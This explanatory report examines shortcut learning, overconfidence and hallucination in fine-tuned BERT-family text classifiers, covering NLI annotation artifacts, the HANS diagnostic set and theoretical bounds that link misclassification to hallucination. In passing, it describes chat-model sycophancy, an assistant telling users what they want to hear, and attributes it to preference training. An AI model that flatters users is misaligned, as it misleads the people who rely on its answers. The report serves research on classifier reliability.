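# Shortcut learning and overconfidence in fine-tuned text classifiers

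## What is a fine-tuned text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable review, or one of a dozen kinds of customer complaint. Since about 2018, the usual way to build one has been to fine-tune an existing language model. The model has already learned general English from a large body of ordinary text, and fine-tuning trains it a little further on examples that people have labelled for the task. Most models used this way are encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers), unlike the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write a continuation of the text. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in October 2018. RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later models of the same family.

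Such a classifier does not generate text, so it cannot invent a court case or flatter its user as a chat model can. Whether it avoids similar problems depends a good deal on how it gets its labels.

### Pretraining: filling in the blanks

Text enters an encoder as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens, an operation called attention. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that tokens in an encoder attend to each other in both directions, while a text generator predicts each word from earlier words only. In "she put the bat back in its cage", an encoder's vector for "bat" can depend on "cage".

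Training a network to predict the next word is pointless if it can see the whole sentence, because the word is already in its input. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. It replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. This mixture was meant to soften the mismatch between training and later use, since the blank symbol never occurs in the texts the finished model reads. The training text was about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, and none of it needed labels.

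To fill the gap in "the film was so ___ that we left after twenty minutes", a network has to detect grammar, topic and tone. The vectors therefore come to encode a good deal of information that is useful for other tasks, but not what a particular developer means by "toxic" or "urgent".

The details of this recipe have since changed. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained ModernBERT, described in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, to fill in blanks as before, but they raised the share of hidden tokens to 30% and used 2 trillion tokens of text, including computer code. They also dropped a second exercise from the original BERT, in which the network judged whether one sentence really followed another, because it added computation without improving performance. ModernBERT comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), both small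 by current standards. It accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while most older encoders stop at 512.

### Fine-tuning: from vectors to labels

BERT puts a special token in front of every input, and the final vector for that token is used to represent the whole text. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models. Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful summary of the text until the model has been fine-tuned.

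The developer adds one linear layer to turn the vector into a choice among labels. The layer has a separate list of 768 weights for each label. It computes a label's score by multiplying each number in the vector by the matching weight and adding up the products. For three labels, the layer has 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million parameters in the pretrained encoder.

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

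p(label *i* | text) = exp(score *i*) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score *K*)]

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose the premise is "a man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis is "a man is making music", and the layer gives a score of 2 to entailment, 0 to neutral and -1 to contradiction. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 8.76, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers "entailment" with a confidence of 0.84, where confidence means the probability it gives to the label it chooses.

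These probabilities sum to one for any input. If the input is a string of random letters, the encoder still produces a vector, the layer still produces three scores, and softmax still divides all the probability among entailment, neutral and contradiction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so 102, 100 and 99 would give the same 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. There is no "none of these" option unless the developer has added it as a label, and no step in the calculation checks whether the text is of a kind the classifier was trained on.

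The standard measure of error in training is cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If entailment is correct in the example above, the loss is -ln(0.84), or about 0.17. If the annotators had marked the pair as a contradiction, the loss would be about 3.17, because the classifier would have been confidently wrong. The training procedure then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts all the weights to lower it. This pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1 (0.16 if entailment is correct), and pushes each other label's score down in proportion to that label's probability.

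Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder as well as the new layer, so all 110 million of the encoder's parameters change along with the 2,304 new ones. This takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each of their sentence tasks, and said that any result in their paper could be replicated in no more than an hour on a single Google cloud processor. Their larger model had the best results on every task in GLUE, the standard collection of English language-understanding tests at the time.

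A model trained this way to give p(label | text), the probability of each label for a given text, is a discriminative classifier. It learns what distinguishes the labels, and its training doesn't require it to learn anything else about the texts.

### Where encoders are in use

BERT-type classifiers are still widely used, even though chat models can also classify text if someone describes the categories in a prompt. In *Finally, a Replacement for BERT*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) counted over a billion downloads of encoders a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 397 million for text generators. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, and those figures are two years old, but the jobs they listed are still typical: finding documents for a search engine or a chat model to draw on, filtering spam and abuse, and spotting personal data in records. In one of their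 examples, the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages for training language models, had to sort through 15 trillion tokens. They had a large generator label a sample, trained a BERT-type classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier over the rest for about $60,000, whereas even a cheap commercial chat model would have cost more than $1 million.

More recent studies reached similar conclusions. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) fine-tuned three encoders on four standard data sets and compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. The encoders were competitive in accuracy and often better, with costs and delays ten to a hundred times lower. Valdes Gonzalez adds that an encoder gives a probability for every label, so its owner can set a threshold below which a person takes over, whereas commercial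 chat services typically return only the answer or a proxy for the probability that is hard to compare between versions. At Climate Policy Radar, which makes climate laws and policies searchable, Dutia (2026) built a small BERT-family classifier to find passages about flows of finance. It scored 0.828 on F1, a measure that combines missed passages and false alarms, compared with 0.846 for GPT-5, and was roughly 10,000 times smaller.

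Many encoders also screen users' messages to chat models or the models' replies, so the encoders' mistakes are failures of a safety system.

### Chat models, and the claim under test

A chat model has a different pretraining task, which is to continue text one token at a time. Its developers then train it on demonstrations of good answers, and after that on human preferences. In this last stage, raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the developers adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chat model's output is open-ended text at every stage.

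Hallucination is the production of plausible false statements by a generative model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions. Their formal account attributes hallucination partly to next-word pretraining. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear instead of what is accurate. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes it to the later stage of training, in which human feedback makes the model both helpful and agreeable.

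This report tests the claim that a model tuned only to classify avoids both. No prominent researcher appears to have published the claim in that form. ModernBERT's developers argue for their model on cost, speed and usefulness instead. The closest argument is in a post on a personal technology blog, Barking Iguana. *The Other Transformers* (2026) points out that a chat model sorting support tickets might return "billing", "Billing" or a polite refusal, while the classifier always "returns one of fourteen integers".

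*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated survey of tools that extract facts from medical papers, ties hallucination to the generative nature of large language models. It reports that models tuned on randomised trials, when given papers that were not trials, supplied the details one would expect a trial to have. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) uses "hallucination" for any predicted label that is not on the permitted list. A fine-tuned encoder cannot hallucinate by this definition, because its design only lets it choose labels from the list.

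So the claim is best treated as an inference from the fixed list of labels. A classifier outputs only a label, so it can't add invented facts. It usually hasn't been trained to please the person reading its answer, so it has no obvious reason to flatter them. Both steps are reasonable, but the first depends on the list and has little to do with the encoder. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* gets the same guarantee from a text generator by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels and taking the highest. A list of permitted answers also doesn't make the chosen answer right. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a clinical study protocol, forces a language model's output into a fixed scheme to prevent invented labels, but keeps a separate category, modelling error, for wrong answers within the scheme. The claim is only of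 practical interest if such errors are rarer in classifiers, or easier to notice, than a chat model's inventions.

### Cues, shortcuts and the data sets that expose them

Cross-entropy depends only on how much probability the classifier gives the correct label, whatever the reason. Suppose that nine out of ten training reviews that name a certain director are favourable. The director's name is then a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but does not make the label correct. A classifier can lower its loss on most of those reviews by raising its score for "favourable" whenever the name appears, just as it can by using the critic's assessment of the film. A decision rule based on a spurious cue is called a shortcut. It works on data similar to the training data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

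A cue that matched a label in the training data often stops matching it when the classifier goes into use. For example, a director whose films got good reviews in the training data may make a bad one, or the company may apply the model to reviews from another country. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers call data like the training set in-distribution and all other data out-of-distribution.

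Ordinary accuracy can completely hide a classifier's use of a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on the director's name might get the following results on a test set of 1,000 reviews.

| Group of reviews | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, names the director | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Unfavourable, names the director | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Favourable, does not name the director | 250 | 235 | 94% |
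| Unfavourable, does not name the director | 250 | 235 | 94% |

Overall accuracy is 93.1%, which would satisfy most developers. But worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, is 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first suspect the cue and mark which texts contain it.

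Much of the evidence on shortcuts in text classifiers comes from four English data sets:

- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, pairs photo captions as premises with hypotheses that crowd workers wrote to order, one for each of the three labels.
- MNLI, or MultiNLI, poses the same task on premises from several genres of speech and writing, with about 392,000 training pairs.
- SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has about 67,000 training phrases and sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label.
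- CivilComments holds readers' comments on news sites, which crowd workers marked as toxic or not. For many comments they also recorded which identities the text mentions, such as female, Muslim or Black.

A shift in the data is not always harmful. MNLI has one test set from the same genres as its training pairs and another from different genres, and the larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the first and 85.9% on the second. But a new genre can contain the same cues as the old ones, especially when crowd workers write the hypotheses under the same instructions. CivilComments allows a more direct check because its identity labels let researchers compare, for example, harmless comments that mention Muslims with harmless comments that mention no identity.

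## Can a classifier hallucinate?

If a hallucination must contain invented content, and a classifier can output only a label from a fixed list, then a classifier cannot hallucinate.

A classifier does choose from a fixed list, and this matters in practice. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reports that BERT-type tools for extracting data from medical papers traditionally looked for exact matches in the text, whereas readers often cannot find where in the document a large language model's answer came from. But chat models also choose from a fixed list, their vocabulary of tokens, each time they extend a text. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post, points out that text generation can be described as a series of classifications. A chat model differs from a classifier in that its choices combine into sentences that nobody listed in advance.

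The premise about invented content is weaker. In the first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They also asked it for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They count both kinds of error as hallucinations, although each answer is only a wrong choice from a short range of possibilities. A classifier with one label for each day of the year could make the same mistake about the birthday.

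### What a wrong label claims

A classifier's label stands for a statement about the input. For example, "entailment" means that the premise entails the hypothesis. If the premise does not entail it, the label is false. Whether a false label counts as a hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined.

OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for cases where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues propose confident error as the standard definition, and treat a response as confident unless it expresses uncertainty. A bare label never expresses uncertainty, so every wrong label from a classifier would count as a hallucination. The field has not settled on this definition. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in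 the title at five major conferences defined it as a confident or plausible error.

They also propose a test that would be easy to adapt to classifiers. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question, with no added hints, gets the right answer from the model, and a confabulation if no rewording does. For a classifier, one could reword the text and see whether the label becomes correct. If it does, the wording caused at least part of the error.

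Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, require an evaluator to first specify what counts as the truth, such as a source document, a database or the real world. An output is then a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false by that standard. A wrong NLI label fits this formal definition, with the premise as the standard. Yet Liu and colleagues reserve the term for errors that reflect a wrong internal picture of the world. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise excludes arbitrary errors. On this narrower view, a wrong label alone does not show whether a classifier hallucinated, because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue may have no picture of the scene at all.

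Researchers also divide hallucinations by what they contradict. For Kalai and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, as the miscounted letters do, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the wrong birthday does. (In older work on summaries, Liu and colleagues explain, "extrinsic" meant only that the source text could not confirm a statement, which might still be true.)

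A wrong NLI label resembles an intrinsic hallucination, since anyone who understands the two sentences can see the mistake without looking anything up. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but a model's summary states that the company exceeded them. An NLI classifier given the article as its premise and that summary sentence as its hypothesis would make the same mistake if it answered "entailment". A classifier that marks claims as true or false without being given any evidence would make extrinsic errors instead.

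### A label for every text

A chat model can say "I don't know", but a standard classifier has to label every text. An experiment in the 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of the problems this can cause. They gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure facts, once without further instructions and once with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

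| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Credit for correct answers only | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The model's knowledge was the same both times, but roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. The proportions would be very different for film reviews or spam, where the text usually contains enough information to determine the label. But a standard classifier always follows the rule in the bottom row, and its output looks the same whether there was strong evidence for the label or almost none.

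### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues also connect hallucination with misclassification mathematically. Their result concerns base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but have not had any chat training. They use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text is valid, and show that if those judgements are often wrong, the model will also generate errors.

The construction has three steps:

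1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The number of texts in each is |V| and |E|. The training texts come from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and err is the total probability that p̂ gives to *E*. In other words, err is how often the model generates an error.
2. Set up a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors picked from *E* with equal chances. The task is to tell them apart.
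3. Use the language model as the classifier. It marks a text as valid if p̂ gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv.

The bound is then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It is the difference between how often the model generates a text that p̂ places above the threshold and how often such a text occurs in the training distribution.

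The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on texts below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must go to errors.

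The bound matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If δ were large, the model could lower its cross-entropy loss by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

### Birthdays

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people appear nowhere in the training sample, and the texts are all the statements that give one of these people a birthday. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model with no information gives each statement the same probability, 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier marks every statement as an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid statements, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No statement's probability is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound gives err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 −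 0, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 0.997.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors if that phrase is among the valid texts. But the phrase is rare in the training distribution and makes up all of the model's output, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a language model can avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by being badly calibrated in this sense. They do not think hallucination is inevitable for finished products, because a system could look up answers in a database and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

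Real training data mentions some birthdays many times, some once and some never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample's items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. They prove that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

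The full theorem subtracts correction terms that are large for small samples. If 20% of facts appear once and calibration is perfect, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples but less than 8% with 1 million.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link. They add that it does not explain why models often generate false references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times in training data. Models may do this because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

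### True-or-false questions

For true-or-false questions the main bound is useless. Each question has one valid answer and one error, so the threshold is 1, no answer exceeds it, and the right-hand side comes to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to decline:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*)·opt(*G*)

*C* is the number of choices, and opt(*G*) is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of a given type can reach with any threshold. With two choices, the bound becomes err ≥ opt(*G*), with no calibration term.

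Their example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of", so it makes the same predictions for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Here opt(*G*) is 1/2, and the model gets at least half of these completions wrong.

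This part of the paper comes closest to describing a fine-tuned classifier. The proof does not require the answers to be sentences, so it would also apply to an NLI model that sampled its label from its three predicted probabilities. Classifiers normally return the most probable label instead, and the theorem does not determine how large opt(*G*) is for BERT on NLI.

### What carries over to classifiers

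The bound means that whatever makes valid and invalid texts hard to tell apart also causes a base model to generate errors. Besides facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues list unsuitable models, errors in the training data, problems too hard to compute, and distribution shift as causes. Their example of distribution shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because it is unlike their training data. Answering "lead" is much like a shortcut error, since lead is usually the heavier of the two. Hallucination and misclassification therefore have common statistical causes.

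The proof does not imply that BERT hallucinates. Its classifier is the language model itself with a threshold, and the argument goes only from misclassification to generation errors. The bound does not predict an error rate for sentiment or NLI, or give any reason to expect a fine-tuned classifier to be confident when it is wrong. It even gives some support to the fixed-label argument, because it suggests that producing valid text is harder than recognising it.

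Some readers doubt how much the result explains. The forum poster, who had read only the abstract and introduction, worried that the reduction was trivial, since setting a threshold on any generator's probabilities turns it into a classifier. The poster also described a chatbot that solves a quadratic equation correctly until it gets a sign wrong in the last line, which looks more like a slip in reasoning than a guess made under uncertainty. Liu and colleagues agree that better calibration and abstention reduce hallucinations, but point out that a model that declines to answer still lacks the knowledge it needed. In support of the theory, *Innovation* (2026) starts from weaker assumptions than an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala and reaches the same qualitative conclusions.

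*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) is the extension most directly relevant to classifiers. It studies a model that receives a claim and outputs only a score between 0 and 1 for whether the claim is a known fact. The model's only constraint is limited memory. The training data is perfect, and anything outside the list of known facts counts as false, so the model never has to predict facts it hasn't seen.

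Guo and Li prove that if facts are rare among plausible claims, a model minimises cross-entropy by giving high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some falsehoods. To accept every fact, the model needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact if it can also accept 1% of falsehoods, and about 10 bits if it can accept only 0.1%. Small networks trained on random strings showed the predicted pattern, as did pretrained language models fine-tuned on ISBNs.

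Guo and Li call these false alarms hallucinations, although the model outputs only a score. Their proof is about arbitrary facts, but most classification tasks have patterns that a model can learn.

### An encoder that answers questions

Some encoders do answer questions about the world. Fine-tuning normally replaces the masked-word head, which filled in blanks during pretraining, with a new layer. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, kept the head and trained the larger ModernBERT on 20 million examples of tasks with one-token answers. The resulting model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, answers multiple-choice questions by filling a blank at the end with the letter of an option.

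It scored 43.06% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 17.16%. The older RoBERTa scored only 33.11% on MMLU with the same method, as Clavié and colleagues report in a companion blog post, *TIL* (2025).

Choosing a wrong letter on MMLU can be an extrinsic error, even though the letters are a fixed list of labels and the fixed-label argument should cover them. One question asks for an expected side effect of creatine, and a model that chooses "muscle cramps" over "gain in body mass" has made a false claim about the world. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct gets more than half of the MMLU questions wrong and cannot decline any of them. SmolLM2-360M, a text generator of similar size, makes the same kind of error more often, scoring 35.8%.

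## What do diagnostic tests of inference show?

An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. In 2018 two research groups independently trained classifiers on hypotheses alone, and both groups' classifiers did far better.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that uses only a text's words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) took a neural network designed for NLI and removed its access to the premise.

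| Data set | Always the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, different genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues also tested their network on eight other NLI data sets. Across all ten, it did better than always guessing the most common label on six, and on the other four it gave every example that label. On one set about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model with access to both sentences had scored 80.6%. The largest relative gains over guessing the most common label were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two sets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

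### How crowd workers left clues

SNLI's crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each photo caption, a task that goes faster with a routine. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one adds that the woman is helping to provide for her family, and the contradiction says that she is not taking money for her sticks.

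Workers relied on the same habits throughout the data. To write an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument") or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a cause, a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "no", "nobody", "never" or "nothing", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

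Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. The example in SNLI's guidelines reduced two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors" for entailment, and added "to catch a stick" for neutral.

Poliak and colleagues measure how much a single word gives away with a simple ratio:

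p(label | word) = hypotheses with that label that contain the word / all hypotheses that contain the word

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would have a value of about one third for each. A word with a value near 1 for one label is almost enough to predict the answer without the premise. But even the most informative words are fairly rare, according to Gururangan and colleagues, so a hypothesis-only classifier must combine many weak clues.

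None of this makes the labels wrong. The sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict the caption. The problem is that words are unevenly distributed across labels, and deleting the easy examples may not fix that. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Hypothesis-only accuracy shows what clues a data set contains, but a model that sees both sentences might not use those clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into an Easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part, which it had not. The best of the three NLI models they tested on both sentences scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

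Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the clues. That seems right, but the models were evidently using the premise too, since 72.7% is far more than a model could get from the hypothesis alone on examples where the hypothesis misled fastText. Some of the gap may also come from ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which would tend to end up in the Hard part.

Researchers still use the method with newer networks. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only model from ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder.

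### HANS and its three heuristics

A cue can also lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only model cannot detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could exploit this by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for this kind of shortcut. Their HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a diagnostic set, meaning that a model using a particular shortcut must fail on known parts of it. It covers three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

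- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

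Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. To keep the tests separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded subsequences from the lexical-overlap examples and constituents from the subsequence examples.

Each heuristic has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000 across the three heuristics. Entailment is the correct label for half of them, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50% overall.

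McCoy and colleagues used two controls to rule out easier explanations for a model's success or failure. First, they chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination the templates allow. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without working out who did what in the premise.

The other control restricts HANS to verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires. For instance, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can recognize this only if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed".

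HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while models trained on MNLI choose among three. HANS combines neutral and contradiction because they are often hard to tell apart in its sentences. If a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but most readers would assume that the help went only one way, which suggests "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The results changed little when they instead added the probabilities of those two labels before choosing, or trained the models with only two labels.

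### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence; and BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment correct (range over heuristics) | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
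|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in every HANS column. All four models scored nearly 100% where the heuristic gives the right answer and mostly below 10% where it gives the wrong one.

Within these averages, BERT's accuracy varied widely by template. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps such as the doctor and the lawyer above, but 39% on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced". A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would have scored 0% on all of these, so BERT must sometimes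 have used other information. The errors fit the heuristics well, but showing that a model depends on a cue requires an experiment that changes the cue itself.

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI is. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The 76% excludes the 105 of 200 workers who failed at least one simple check question. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so difficult sentences alone would not explain why almost all of the models' errors were in one half.

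### Why MNLI rewards the overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each heuristic. The lexical-overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly with another shortcut, by predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in every 3,000 in the training set, from which the model could learn that word order matters.

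BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that BERT-base was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. They argue that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT apply this knowledge to inference.

To test this explanation, they added 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. None of the new pairs appeared in HANS itself. BERT's score then rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

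To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some out of the extra training data and tested BERT on those. It got 100% on subject-object swaps without having trained on any, so it had learned something beyond the individual templates.

But when the extra data contained only passives with non-entailed hypotheses, BERT got every passive with an entailed hypothesis wrong, and the reverse happened when the extra data contained only entailed ones. BERT seems to have replaced the overlap rule with a new shortcut based on the passive itself.

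The extra data also helped on another research group's test, which paired comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with versions that swapped the two animals. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred BERTs

Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data does not produce exactly the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on the same MNLI training data, starting from the same pretrained encoder each time. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples.

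The 100 models' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. But their accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

Accuracy varied most on particular templates. On subject-object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%, so the original BERT's 0% was at the bottom of the range. Some failures were much more consistent, with no model scoring above 4% on passives with non-entailed hypotheses or above 14% on non-entailed subsequences overall.

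A developer who picked one of these models by its MNLI score would have had almost no way to tell which kind it was. None of the models was excellent, since 55% is only slightly better than guessing.

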